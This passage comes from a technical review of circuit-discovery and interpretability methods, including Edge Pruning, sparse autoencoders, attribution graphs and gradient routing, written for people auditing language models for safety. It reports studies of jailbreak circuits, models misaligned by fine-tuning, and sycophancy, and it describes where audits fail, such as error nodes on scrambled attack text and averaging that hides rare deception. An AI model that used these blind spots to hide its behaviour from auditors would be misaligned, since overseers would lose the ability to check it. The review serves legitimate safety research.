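Scoring each edge separately can go wrong even when the scores are exact. If A and B were both 3, patching either one would change nothing, and a method that ranked edges by their individual effects would discard both. Mask learning avoids this by choosing all the edges together. It gives each edge a mask z between 0 and 1, and the edge then carries

z × (its current value) + (1 − z) × (its corrupted value).

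A mask of 1 leaves the edge intact, and a mask of 0 removes it. The model's own weights stay fixed while training adjusts the masks to minimise

mismatch with the full model + λ × (number of edges kept),

where λ is the penalty for each edge.

In the small network, let the mismatch be the difference between M and 7, and let λ be 0.5. With all four edges, the loss is 2. Dropping the edge from B to D lowers it to 1.5, and dropping C's edge as well raises it back to 2, so the best circuit is the one ACDC found. If λ is 2, the three losses are 8, 6 and 5, and the best circuit also leaves out C's edge, although the model uses it. The size of a learned circuit therefore depends partly on the penalty the researcher chooses, so an audit that reports a small part should also report how its size changes with the penalty.

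A researcher can try every subset of four edges, but the edges of GPT-2 small have 2 to the power of 32,491 subsets. Gradient-based training can search this space if each mask can vary continuously from 0 to 1, but a mask may then settle at a value in between. In the example, a mask of 2/3 on the edge from A to D supplies exactly the 2 that D needs. The penalty would push the mask down to that value, leaving the edge only partly in the circuit.

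Edge Pruning, introduced by Bhaskar and colleagues, adds random noise to each mask, stretches its range slightly beyond 0 and 1, and clips the result, so that many masks land on exactly 0 or 1 during training. A straight-through estimator instead rounds every mask to 0 or 1 when the model runs, but calculates the gradient as though the rounding had not happened. The model therefore always runs a circuit that either includes or excludes each edge, although the gradient is only approximate.

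Edge Pruning uses KL divergence as its mismatch. Instead of a fixed penalty for each edge, it has a target t for the share of edges to remove. If the current share is s, the penalty is

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²,

and training raises λ₁ and λ₂ for as long as s falls short of t. The method also gives each node a mask that can remove all of its outgoing edges at once, because edge masks alone had difficulty reaching small circuits. At the end, it converts every edge's mask to 0 or 1, and the surviving edges form the circuit.

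Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should predict "Juana". Each circuit kept about 3.4% of the edges.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
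| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP circuits were both worse than guessing. Edge Pruning did much better, and its running time barely changed with more examples because the number of training steps was fixed. That would help an auditor studying a behaviour that takes many varied prompts to define. The comparison included plain EAP but not EAP-IG.

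The same team then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B. The task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)", either from an instruction or after three worked examples. The circuit for the instruction prompts kept 1,041 of the model's 3,872,820 edges and was 79.25% accurate, against 82% for the full model. The circuit for prompts with worked examples kept 1,464 edges and was 87.25% accurate, against 89.25%. Each search removed more than 99.96% of the edges and lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points.

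Despite similar accuracy, the two circuits gave the same answer as the full model on only 90% and 91.25% of prompts. Disagreement on about one prompt in ten is a serious problem for an auditor looking for rare failures. Interpreting the circuits is also a problem, because Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted only a small region of one and left a complete account to future work. The nodes in these circuits are whole attention heads and whole layers of neurons, although similar searches can run over learned features instead.

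Edge Pruning also needs a lot of memory. Once each edge has its own mask, the components in a layer no longer all read the same residual stream, so the software has to store the earlier outputs separately. The CodeLlama experiment used 32 H100s. *SafeSeek* (2026) has since trained similar masks to find circuits for safety behaviours. The training rewards only a matching output, so a learned circuit can reach that output by a different computation from the full model's and needs separate tests.

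### Benchmarks and larger models

The most widely used comparison of these methods is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). It covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four kinds of task: indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. None of the tasks requires a model to work out what someone believes.

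Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges up. The benchmark measures faithfulness, f, on the same scale that Rai and colleagues use, where a circuit that matches the full model scores 1. One of its two overall scores is the area between the curve of f and the line at 1 as the circuit grows from nothing to the whole model. A perfect method scores 0, and random circuits score about 0.7.

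EAP-IG achieved the best results on average, and Bayat Makou and colleagues still described it as the best in June 2026. On IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where lower scores are better, EAP-IG scored 0.02, a mask-learning method 0.03 and plain EAP 0.15. Exact patching did worse, at 0.49, even though it measures the effects that EAP-IG estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they had to run it on fewer examples and because it tests each edge separately. Neither exact patching nor the mask-learning method has a score on the larger models, because exact patching took too long and the mask-learning method needed too much memory.

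An auditor should be cautious about these scores because they are weak evidence about small circuits. Each score is an area over all circuit sizes, so circuits with less than 1% of the edges barely affect it. A method whose circuits failed completely below 1% and matched the model perfectly above it would still score about 0.01, the same as EAP scored on IOI in Llama-3.1 8B. On the harder science questions, the best method scored 0.18 in the same model, which could mean that every circuit with less than about 18% of the edges failed.

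A method can also score well on faithfulness but recover the circuit poorly. Mueller and colleagues included a model that researchers had trained to contain a known IOI circuit, and checked whether each method scored the circuit's edges above the others. Given one edge from the circuit and one from outside it, EAP-IG scored the circuit's edge higher about 71% of the time, where chance is 50%. A variant that blends activations inside the network instead of inputs reached 81%.

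Evidence from a safety task points to the same difficulty with small circuits. Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, searched Llama-2-7B-chat for the circuit that starts a compliant answer to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. EAP's circuits were unfaithful when they contained less than 10% of the model's 1,592,881 edges, while learned masks produced faithful circuits of similar size. EAP's 10% threshold is about 159,000 edges, which is still far too many for a person to read.

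The result is weaker evidence against gradient methods in general. Mehrbod and colleagues used plain EAP and replaced the removed edges' values with zeros instead of values from a corrupted prompt. Hanna and colleagues note that zeros may lie outside a model's normal range of activity and can break the model even when the ablated nodes are unimportant. The two searches also optimised different measures. An auditor could reasonably decide not to use this version of EAP to find small circuits, but would need to test EAP-IG with corrupted prompts separately.

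Combining methods can reduce their individual weaknesses. Syed and colleagues recommended running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that survive, because the combination recovered a known circuit better than EAP alone. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. One team used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning and averaged the result with those of three gradient methods. On the multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, this improved the score from EAP-IG's 0.08 to 0.04 (lower is better). The team's results cover only the two smallest models.

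Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign when it resampled the prompts, and also changed how it selected the remaining edges. The resulting circuits were among the best on several tasks, but they did worse than EAP-IG on the multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, scoring 0.45 against 0.14 (lower is better). An auditor therefore cannot assume that an improvement on one model will carry over to another.

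By 2026, software had made some of these searches routine on models with billions of weights. CircuitKIT, a toolkit from Seth and colleagues, includes thirteen search algorithms, with EAP-IG as the recommended default. Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on two tasks in models from six families, the largest with 2.8 billion weights, and had to change only the model's name to switch models. Every circuit recovered at least 91% of the behaviour when the components outside it received corrupted values.

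With the settings used, however, these circuits kept about 70% of the nodes, which in Llama-3.2-1B meant 371 of 528 attention heads and neuron layers. The experiment shows that the search runs on larger models, but it gives no evidence that the relevant part of those models is small enough to read. The toolkit's comparison of six algorithms covers only GPT-2 small, partly because one of its mask-learning methods needs more memory as the model grows. In that comparison, EAP took 66 seconds and ACDC took 3,322 seconds, including circuit evaluation.

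A capability as broad as social reasoning would require many searches, and all the methods described so far start from scratch for each behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to remove edges, rewarding it when the remaining circuit is faithful. A single trained agent found faithful circuits for the twelve behaviours it was trained on, and it also worked on new behaviours without another search. This could greatly reduce the compute needed for repeated searches, but constructing contrast pairs would remain a bottleneck. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this as substantially harder for natural text or multi-step behaviour than for sentence templates such as IOI.

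## Searching among learned features and parameter components

Circuits made of whole attention heads and neuron layers, like those that Edge Pruning found in CodeLlama-13B, are hard to interpret because even a single neuron can represent several concepts, and a single computation can spread over several attention heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) split the weights that determine where a small model attends into components, most of which extended across every head in their layer.

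Researchers have therefore looked for better units. Some train a second network to find features in the model's activity, and others split the weights into components. There is also evidence that ordinary neurons work better than most researchers assumed.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity at one place in a model as a few active features out of many. If h is the list of d numbers at that place, the autoencoder computes

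z = f(W₁h + b₁)

h′ = W₂z + b₂.

Here z lists the activities of n features, and f sets negative values to zero. Some versions of f also keep only the largest few values. Training adjusts the W's and b's so that h′ is close to h while most of z is zero. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that n is often at least 32 times d.

In the earlier example of two neurons that store features A, B and C, the autoencoder has three features, each of which reads and writes along one of the three arrows. When A alone is active with strength 1, f removes the negative readouts for B and C, so z is (1, 0, 0) and h′ matches h exactly. When A and B are both active with strength 1, they interfere, so z is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The autoencoder identifies the right concepts but reproduces only half of the activity. The missing half is reconstruction error, which none of the features represents.

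A person or a language model labels a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely. Researchers have not agreed on how to judge whether a label is right.

### Narrowing two million features to a hundred

OpenAI typically uses autoencoders with about two million features, which it calls latents, so an auditor needs a way to find the few that matter for one behaviour. Its researchers first did this by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning that had made it misbehave, and selecting the features whose activity differed most. They then strengthened or weakened each selected feature while a model wrote answers, and had a language model grade them.

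The second step, a causal test, took too much compute to run on every feature, so it covered only the features shortlisted in the first step. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) point out in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that the features that change most need not cause the behaviour. The shortlist could therefore miss a feature that does cause it. The comparison also requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves.

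Their newer method needs one model. The researchers sample several answers to the same prompt and pair an answer that shows the behaviour with one that doesn't. For a feature with direction d, the score at each token of the prompt is

score = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d),

where a is the model's activity at a middle layer and ā is its average over many prompts. The gradient g gives the rate at which the answer's loss, the negative logarithm of its probability, changes with a. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the feature returned to its average activity. If g · d is −0.2 and (a − ā) · d is 3, the score is 0.6, which means that removing the feature would cut the answer's probability by about 45%. The researchers average the scores over the prompt's tokens, subtract the average for the other answer in the pair, and average again over all pairs. They keep the 100 features with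 the highest results, or 0.005% of two million.

They tried this with 35 pairs of answers on a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and with 148 pairs on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. In both cases, the new list contained more features that could steer the model towards or away from the behaviour than a list based on differences in activity, and those features had a larger average effect.

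The same feature topped both lists. Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It responds most strongly to heated political argument, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

Pairing answers instead of prompts spares an auditor the difficult work of constructing pairs of contrasting prompts. But the model must already have shown the behaviour, so the method cannot search for a kind of manipulation that nobody has seen. It also returns a ranked list of features from one layer rather than a circuit, so it doesn't show what activates the features or how they lead to the answer. Because the score relies on a gradient, it can miss a feature whose effect has reached a ceiling, as plain attribution patching can.

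### Transcoders and attribution graphs

To connect features into a circuit, researchers need to know how the model computes one feature from another. An autoencoder describes the activity at one place in the model but not the computation between places. A transcoder has the same structure but learns to predict a neuron layer's output from its input, so researchers can substitute it for that layer.

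In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that neuron layer and all later ones. They trained versions with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They estimate that training a 5-million-feature transcoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,844 hours on one H100. An auditor could reuse the trained transcoder for every question about that model.

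Substituting the transcoder for all the neuron layers gives a replacement model. The largest replacement for the research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by including only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement whose predictions differ from the original's half the time cannot be audited in its place.

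The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add a correction for the transcoder's error at each layer and token, and fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values the original model used. This model matches the original's output exactly on that prompt, and every step is linear except for each feature's threshold.

The linear steps make it possible to compute edges exactly. The edge from feature s to feature t is

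(activity of s) × (weight from s to t).

The weight measures how strongly the direction that s writes, after passing through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns, matches the direction that t reads. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.5 and an error term contributes −0.5, the total input is 3, and the edges account for all of it. One backward pass computes every edge into a feature.

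These edges form an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The model also used a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated "California" features, it answered "Sacramento".

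### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the table of scaled edges, A² gives the influence along paths of two edges, A³ along paths of three, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is

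A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses similar thresholds, 80% for nodes and 95% for edges, after first limiting the graph to 4,096 features.

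The threshold largely determines how big the circuit looks. The table shows one graph, for a prompt that asks the research model to complete an acronym. The last column is the share of influential nodes' inputs that the graph still explains, counting pruned nodes as errors.

| Influence kept | Nodes | Inputs explained |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 87% |
| 90% | 137 | 83% |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 70% |
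| 70% | 27 | 58% |

An auditor who reports a 55-node circuit for this prompt should therefore also report that 30% of the inputs to its important nodes are unexplained.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from these successes, and they say that even there they describe only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

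A trace can fail because it reaches an error node, which represents whatever the transcoder could not reproduce. Error nodes influence later features but have no incoming edges, so the trace stops there. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they could not trace what had activated the refusal features. They suggest that the transcoder performs poorly on text unlike its training data. This is a serious limitation for a safety audit because attacks often rely on unusual text.

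Fixing the attention patterns also means that the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for the correct option but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Questions about where Sally will look for her marble may have the same problem, since the model has to choose between two places named in the story.

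The graphs also omit inactive features, although a behaviour can occur because a feature was switched off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, so explaining why the model invents an answer may require knowing why a "can't answer" feature was inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, so this search also depends on choosing a good contrast.

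Finally, the replacement model may produce the same activity through different steps. In one example with a separate transcoder for each layer, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features repeatedly activate each other. The cross-layer version collapses this chain into features at the first layer. That makes the graph shorter and easier to read, but if the original model also has the chain, the graph misrepresents how the model works. Across many pairs of features, the influence predicted by the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. This is good evidence that the graphs identify real connections, but not that any particular edge is correct.

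### Are learned features necessary?

Neurons would avoid some of these problems because they belong to the original model, so a circuit of neurons has no reconstruction error. The usual objection is that such circuits would be too large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenged that objection with experiments at the research organisation Transluce on Llama 3.1 8B.

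The task was subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers used four sentence templates, with 300 training pairs and 40 test pairs for each. They found that about 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control the behaviour. A circuit of about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, and ablating that circuit removed almost all of the preference.

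Two changes made the circuits this small. Earlier comparisons had used the values that a neuron layer adds to the residual stream, each of which mixes the outputs of many neurons. Arora and colleagues measured each neuron before this mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which treats non-linear steps as fixed multipliers during the backward pass. RelP needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needed ten. With both changes, circuits of neurons were about as small and faithful as circuits of autoencoder features.

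A small circuit doesn't require learned features, which weakens the case for using them. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders produced much better graphs than neurons, but they set low neuron activities to zero. Arora and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would have run the full tracing method on unmodified neurons.

A circuit with few neurons can still be difficult to read. Starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to recover just over 80% of the behaviour. When they traced the Dallas question in the chat version of the same model, they found 257 neurons with high scores and selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. Those 23 fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched the groups found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's answer. But an audit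 couldn't ignore the other 234 neurons just because their descriptions were less helpful, and the researchers acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

A small circuit also doesn't show that its neurons have only one role. A neuron may reliably track plural subjects in these templates and do something else in other text. That might be acceptable for an auditor with one narrow question, but it becomes a problem when the question covers many situations, because the neuron's role may change between them.

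### Splitting the weights

Transcoders and autoencoders are separate networks, so they can learn concepts that the original model doesn't use in its computation. Lucius Bushnaq raised this concern with the example of a model that draws animals. He and colleagues at Goodfire instead divide up the model's own weights, an approach called parameter decomposition.

A weight matrix W turns one list of numbers into another. The method writes it as a sum of simple matrices,

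W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where Δ is a small remainder that makes the sum exact. For an input x, the first component adds (v₁ · x)u₁ to the output. It reads how much of x lies along v₁ and writes that amount along u₁. If v₁ · x is 0, the component does nothing on that input. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows the method to separate mechanisms that share neurons. A component can also span several attention heads.

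A matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and training favors a decomposition in which each input needs few components. A second network rates, from 0 to 1, how necessary each component is at each token. The model's output should stay the same when the unnecessary components are reduced or removed in any combination. Training cannot try every combination, so it uses random ones and ones chosen to change the output the most. The latter give adversarial parameter decomposition its name.

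Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 weight matrices, not counting those that convert tokens to numbers and back, into 38,912 components. Only 9,972 of these were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token, or 2.1% of those in use.

The table shows how well the model predicts text without Δ when different components are switched on. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model took to reach the same loss.

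| Components switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary ones, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those rated above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those rated above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The components together reproduce the model well, but those rated necessary perform only as well as the model did 12% of the way through training. Loss improves slowly late in training, so even a small increase in loss corresponds to a large share of training. When an earlier project replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature autoencoder, the result performed like a model 10% of the way through training. Still, an auditor who read only the components rated necessary would miss much of what the model learned in the last 88% of its training.

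One advantage of the method over learned features is that when Bushnaq and colleagues allowed more components, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas transcoders divided broad features into narrower ones as they grew. The main uncertainty is whether the method works on large models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested it on one weight matrix from Gemma-2-2B. A language model was given five texts, four that activated one component and one that activated a different component, and asked to find the odd one out. It succeeded 20% of the time, no better than chance.

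Cao and colleagues raised this to 62% with a method that ties each component to a feature in the model's activity. They also trained each component to reproduce the output of its own matrix, without using the model's final output. They applied their method to models as large as Qwen-3-8B, but in their main comparison they decomposed only one matrix per model. The result from the 67-million-parameter model is therefore better evidence about decomposing a whole network, although that model is more than 100 times smaller than Qwen-3-8B.

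### From one prompt to a relevant part

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, whereas a safety question covers many prompts. The graph's attention patterns and error nodes are specific to that prompt, so its edges may not apply to other prompts. An auditor looking for the part of a model that reasons about other people has to combine many graphs or find connections that don't depend on the prompt.

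A model can use noticeably different components on similar prompts. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how their model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" and "his" after "The prince lost". The graph for the first prompt had 150 components and the graph for the second had 160, counting a component separately at each token. They shared 95, so the two graphs together contain 215. Covering both prompts therefore means reading 43% more components than covering the first alone, although the prompts differ by only one noun. The model was very small and the task very simple.

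One way to avoid merging graphs is to use the weights between transcoder features, some of which are the same for every prompt. Many of these weights are misleading, because two features can have a strong connection but never be active together. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by multiplying the weight from feature i to feature j by

(average of aᵢaⱼ) / (average of aⱼ),

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the features' activities over many texts. This removes connections between features that never occur together, but it also hides inhibition. If feature i always switches feature j off, the average of aᵢaⱼ is 0, and the adjusted weight is 0 however strong the inhibition. A connection that switches off refusal could disappear from the map for this reason.

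Restricting the features to one narrow task worked better. Ameisen and colleagues studied additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a map in which most connections made sense. They had mislabelled several features when relying on ordinary text examples, but they could test all 10,000 problems and see exactly when each feature was active. A similar map for the 18-layer research model covers 2,931 features. Social reasoning has no complete list of inputs, so an auditor could not check a map of it in the same way. There is also no reason to expect social reasoning to involve fewer features than addition.

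The alternative is to merge graphs from a sample of prompts. The same word can appear at different positions in different prompts, so the merged graph has to track features without regard to position. If the software combines positions before deciding which features to trace further, a feature that contributes +3 at one token and −3 at another will total 0 and disappear. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, avoids this by combining positions only after it has traced the graph.

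The auditor then needs a rule for combining scores. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) merges graphs for several phrasings of one fact. It adds up each feature's scores within a prompt, divides by that prompt's median so that no prompt dominates, and discards features whose effect changes sign between prompts. If s₁ to sₘ are a feature's scores on m prompts, the combined score is

((s₁^ρ + … + sₘ^ρ) / m)^(1/ρ).

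Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four prompts, and another scores 4 on one prompt and 0 on the rest. With ρ = ½, the combined scores are 1 and 0.25, so the recurring feature ranks higher. With ρ = 2, they are 1 and 2, so the order reverses. An auditor looking for rare but dangerous behaviour should prefer the larger ρ, because averaging tends to hide such behaviour. The rule about changes of sign is also risky, because a feature that encourages a false answer in one conversation and discourages it in another may be central to deception.

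Merging is harder when a transcoder has split one concept into many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Unless someone grouped the features first, a merged graph would therefore treat one function as several unrelated ones. They grouped features by hand because no automatic method they tried covered every case. The forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a later method that groups features by how they respond to a set of test prompts. On two circuits about capital cities, features accounted for an average of 83% of the inputs to influential nodes, but only 53% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. The rest started at error nodes or pruned nodes.

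The merged part must also still work on each of the original prompts, and it may not, because a component that is necessary on one prompt may interfere on another. Bushnaq and colleagues ran a simpler search that tested the selected components only with everything else switched off, and it found just six for the princess prompt. Those six raised the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.895, but the probability fell below 0.0005 when other components were switched back on in the most damaging combination. Combining such small graphs could therefore break the behaviours that each one seemed to explain.

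Adversarial parameter decomposition is designed to prevent this. If unnecessary components are harmless in any combination, an auditor can combine the components for two prompts and still get the right output on both. The decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model meets this condition only partly, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness merging requires. Cao and colleagues left out the training objectives for this condition because they found mixed or negative effects, so their components are more readable but lack the property that would make merging safe.

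## Training networks so that the relevant part is separate

The searches described so far all start with a finished network that wasn't trained to keep its abilities separate. Developers could instead change the training by giving each neuron so few connections that circuits stay small, confining what the network learns from certain examples to a region chosen beforehand, or building the network from modules and training one of them for social reasoning. Researchers have tried all three methods, and some make the relevant part easy for an auditor to find but not to understand.

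### Keeping only the largest weights

The network with the quotation-mark circuit came from weight-sparse training. Gao and colleagues started with a dense network, in which almost every weight is nonzero, and gradually made it sparse. After each training update, they kept the largest weights in every matrix by absolute value and set the rest to zero. They kept the same share of weights in each matrix and lowered that share over time, until the sparsest models had about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. Updates still applied to all the weights, so a zeroed weight could return if an update made it larger in absolute value than one of the kept weights.

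Suppose a matrix connects 2,000 channels (the individual numbers in the residual stream) to 8,000 neurons, so it has 16 million weights. If only 1 in 1,000 of those weights stays nonzero, each neuron reads from two channels on average. Spreading one concept over many neurons then becomes harder, because each extra neuron uses some of the few remaining connections.

To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model trained on Python code chooses between two continuations. For each task, they used learned masks to find the smallest circuit that reached a given loss, both in the sparse model and in a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges. Researchers still need to test separately whether a small circuit works as the full model does.

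A small circuit can also remain connected to the network around it. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9. Some of its nodes respond only to quotation marks across all the training text, but others also respond to something else.

The main drawback of sparse models is reduced capability. With the size of the network fixed, removing more weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Gao and colleagues improved both by making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant, which leaves fewer connections per neuron. But they struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely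 ever to match the most capable ones, but hope to build a series of them up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. A developer could therefore study sparse models but could not realistically sell one in place of its best model.

### Understanding a weight on all inputs

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether one short description could explain what a weight does across the whole training distribution. If it could, an auditor would have much less reason to worry that a component behaves differently outside the prompts used to find it.

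The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They gave those places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. For example, one function returns true when the current word is "import" or "from". To score a function, they removed the weight only where the function was false, and then only where it was true.

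Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the function is true cuts that increase to 0.0001, those positions account for 90% of the effect. If restoring it only where the function is false cuts the increase to 0.00095, those positions account for 5%. A function passes if the first percentage is at least 75%, the second is at most 25%, and the function is true at no more than half of all positions. The last condition excludes functions so broad that they would fit any weight.

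The researchers chose the best function using one sample of text and tested it on others. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The stricter test required a reliably high average over ten new samples.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
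| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on varied text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so the difference between them is good evidence that sparsity makes individual weights easier to describe. Weights that affected the loss more were also easier to describe, and about a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passed the stricter test. The four models ranked in the same order when a different language model wrote the functions, although the percentages changed by as much as 30 points.

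Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the stricter test. Some of them may have a simple role that the functions couldn't express, since a function could refer only to nearby tokens. It couldn't check whether a phrase refers to a person, for example, which is the kind of condition an audit of social reasoning would need. A description that passes shows when a weight matters but not what it contributes, and the researchers tested it only on text similar to the training data.

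### Bridges to an existing model

To learn about a dense model from a sparse one, an auditor needs evidence that the two work in the same way. Gao and colleagues tried to supply it with bridges, which translate between the activity of a dense model and that of a sparse model trained to accompany it. There is a bridge before every attention layer and every neuron layer. If d is the dense model's activity at one of these places and s is the sparse model's, the bridge consists of an encoder E and a decoder D such that

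E(d) ≈ s

D(s) ≈ d.

Even when translation between the two models is accurate, they could use similar states differently, so training also runs hybrids of the two. Each hybrid starts processing a prompt in one model, translates the activity at a single place, and finishes in the other model. Training adjusts the sparse model's weights to bring the hybrid's predictions closer to the dense model's.

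The researchers tried this with two four-layer models. In the sparse model, they found a channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They gave both models a string that opened with a double mark and calculated the change that would make the channel's activity match its activity after a single mark. The decoder converted this into a change in the dense model's activity, and that model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit to a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

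These edits show that a channel in the sparse model can identify a direction that the dense model uses. They are much weaker evidence that the sparse circuit describes the dense model's whole procedure, because Gao and colleagues selected the channels by hand and reported only two examples.

Gao and colleagues propose saving computation by bridging the sparse and dense models only on a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception, but they haven't tested this. If a hybrid of the two models makes different predictions from the dense model on some prompts, the sparse model can't explain the dense model's behavior on them. The training also wouldn't push the models to agree on inputs outside the chosen set, so the audit could miss deception in an unfamiliar situation. To get around the inefficiency of sparse training, OpenAI suggests extracting circuits from dense models or finding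 more efficient ways to train interpretable models.

### Sending what a network learns to a chosen place

Gradient routing makes a part easy to find without making it sparse. In ordinary training, an example changes a weight w by

−η × ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss on that example and η sets the size of the step. Gradient routing multiplies this by a mask that depends on both the example and the weight:

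−η × m × ∂L/∂w.

If m is 0, that example doesn't change the weight, although the weight still contributes to the prediction. A developer can give examples about viruses a mask of 0 everywhere except in one region, so that the network stores what it learns from them in that region. Deleting the region after training should remove the knowledge.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, who invented the method, argued in *Gradient Routing* (2024) that fully understanding an AI system "is not necessary" if developers can understand or control a limited set of safety-critical properties, such as the capacity for deception. In an early experiment, they trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct the images from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the second half. A separate decoder that received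 only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same blur for every image of 0 to 4.

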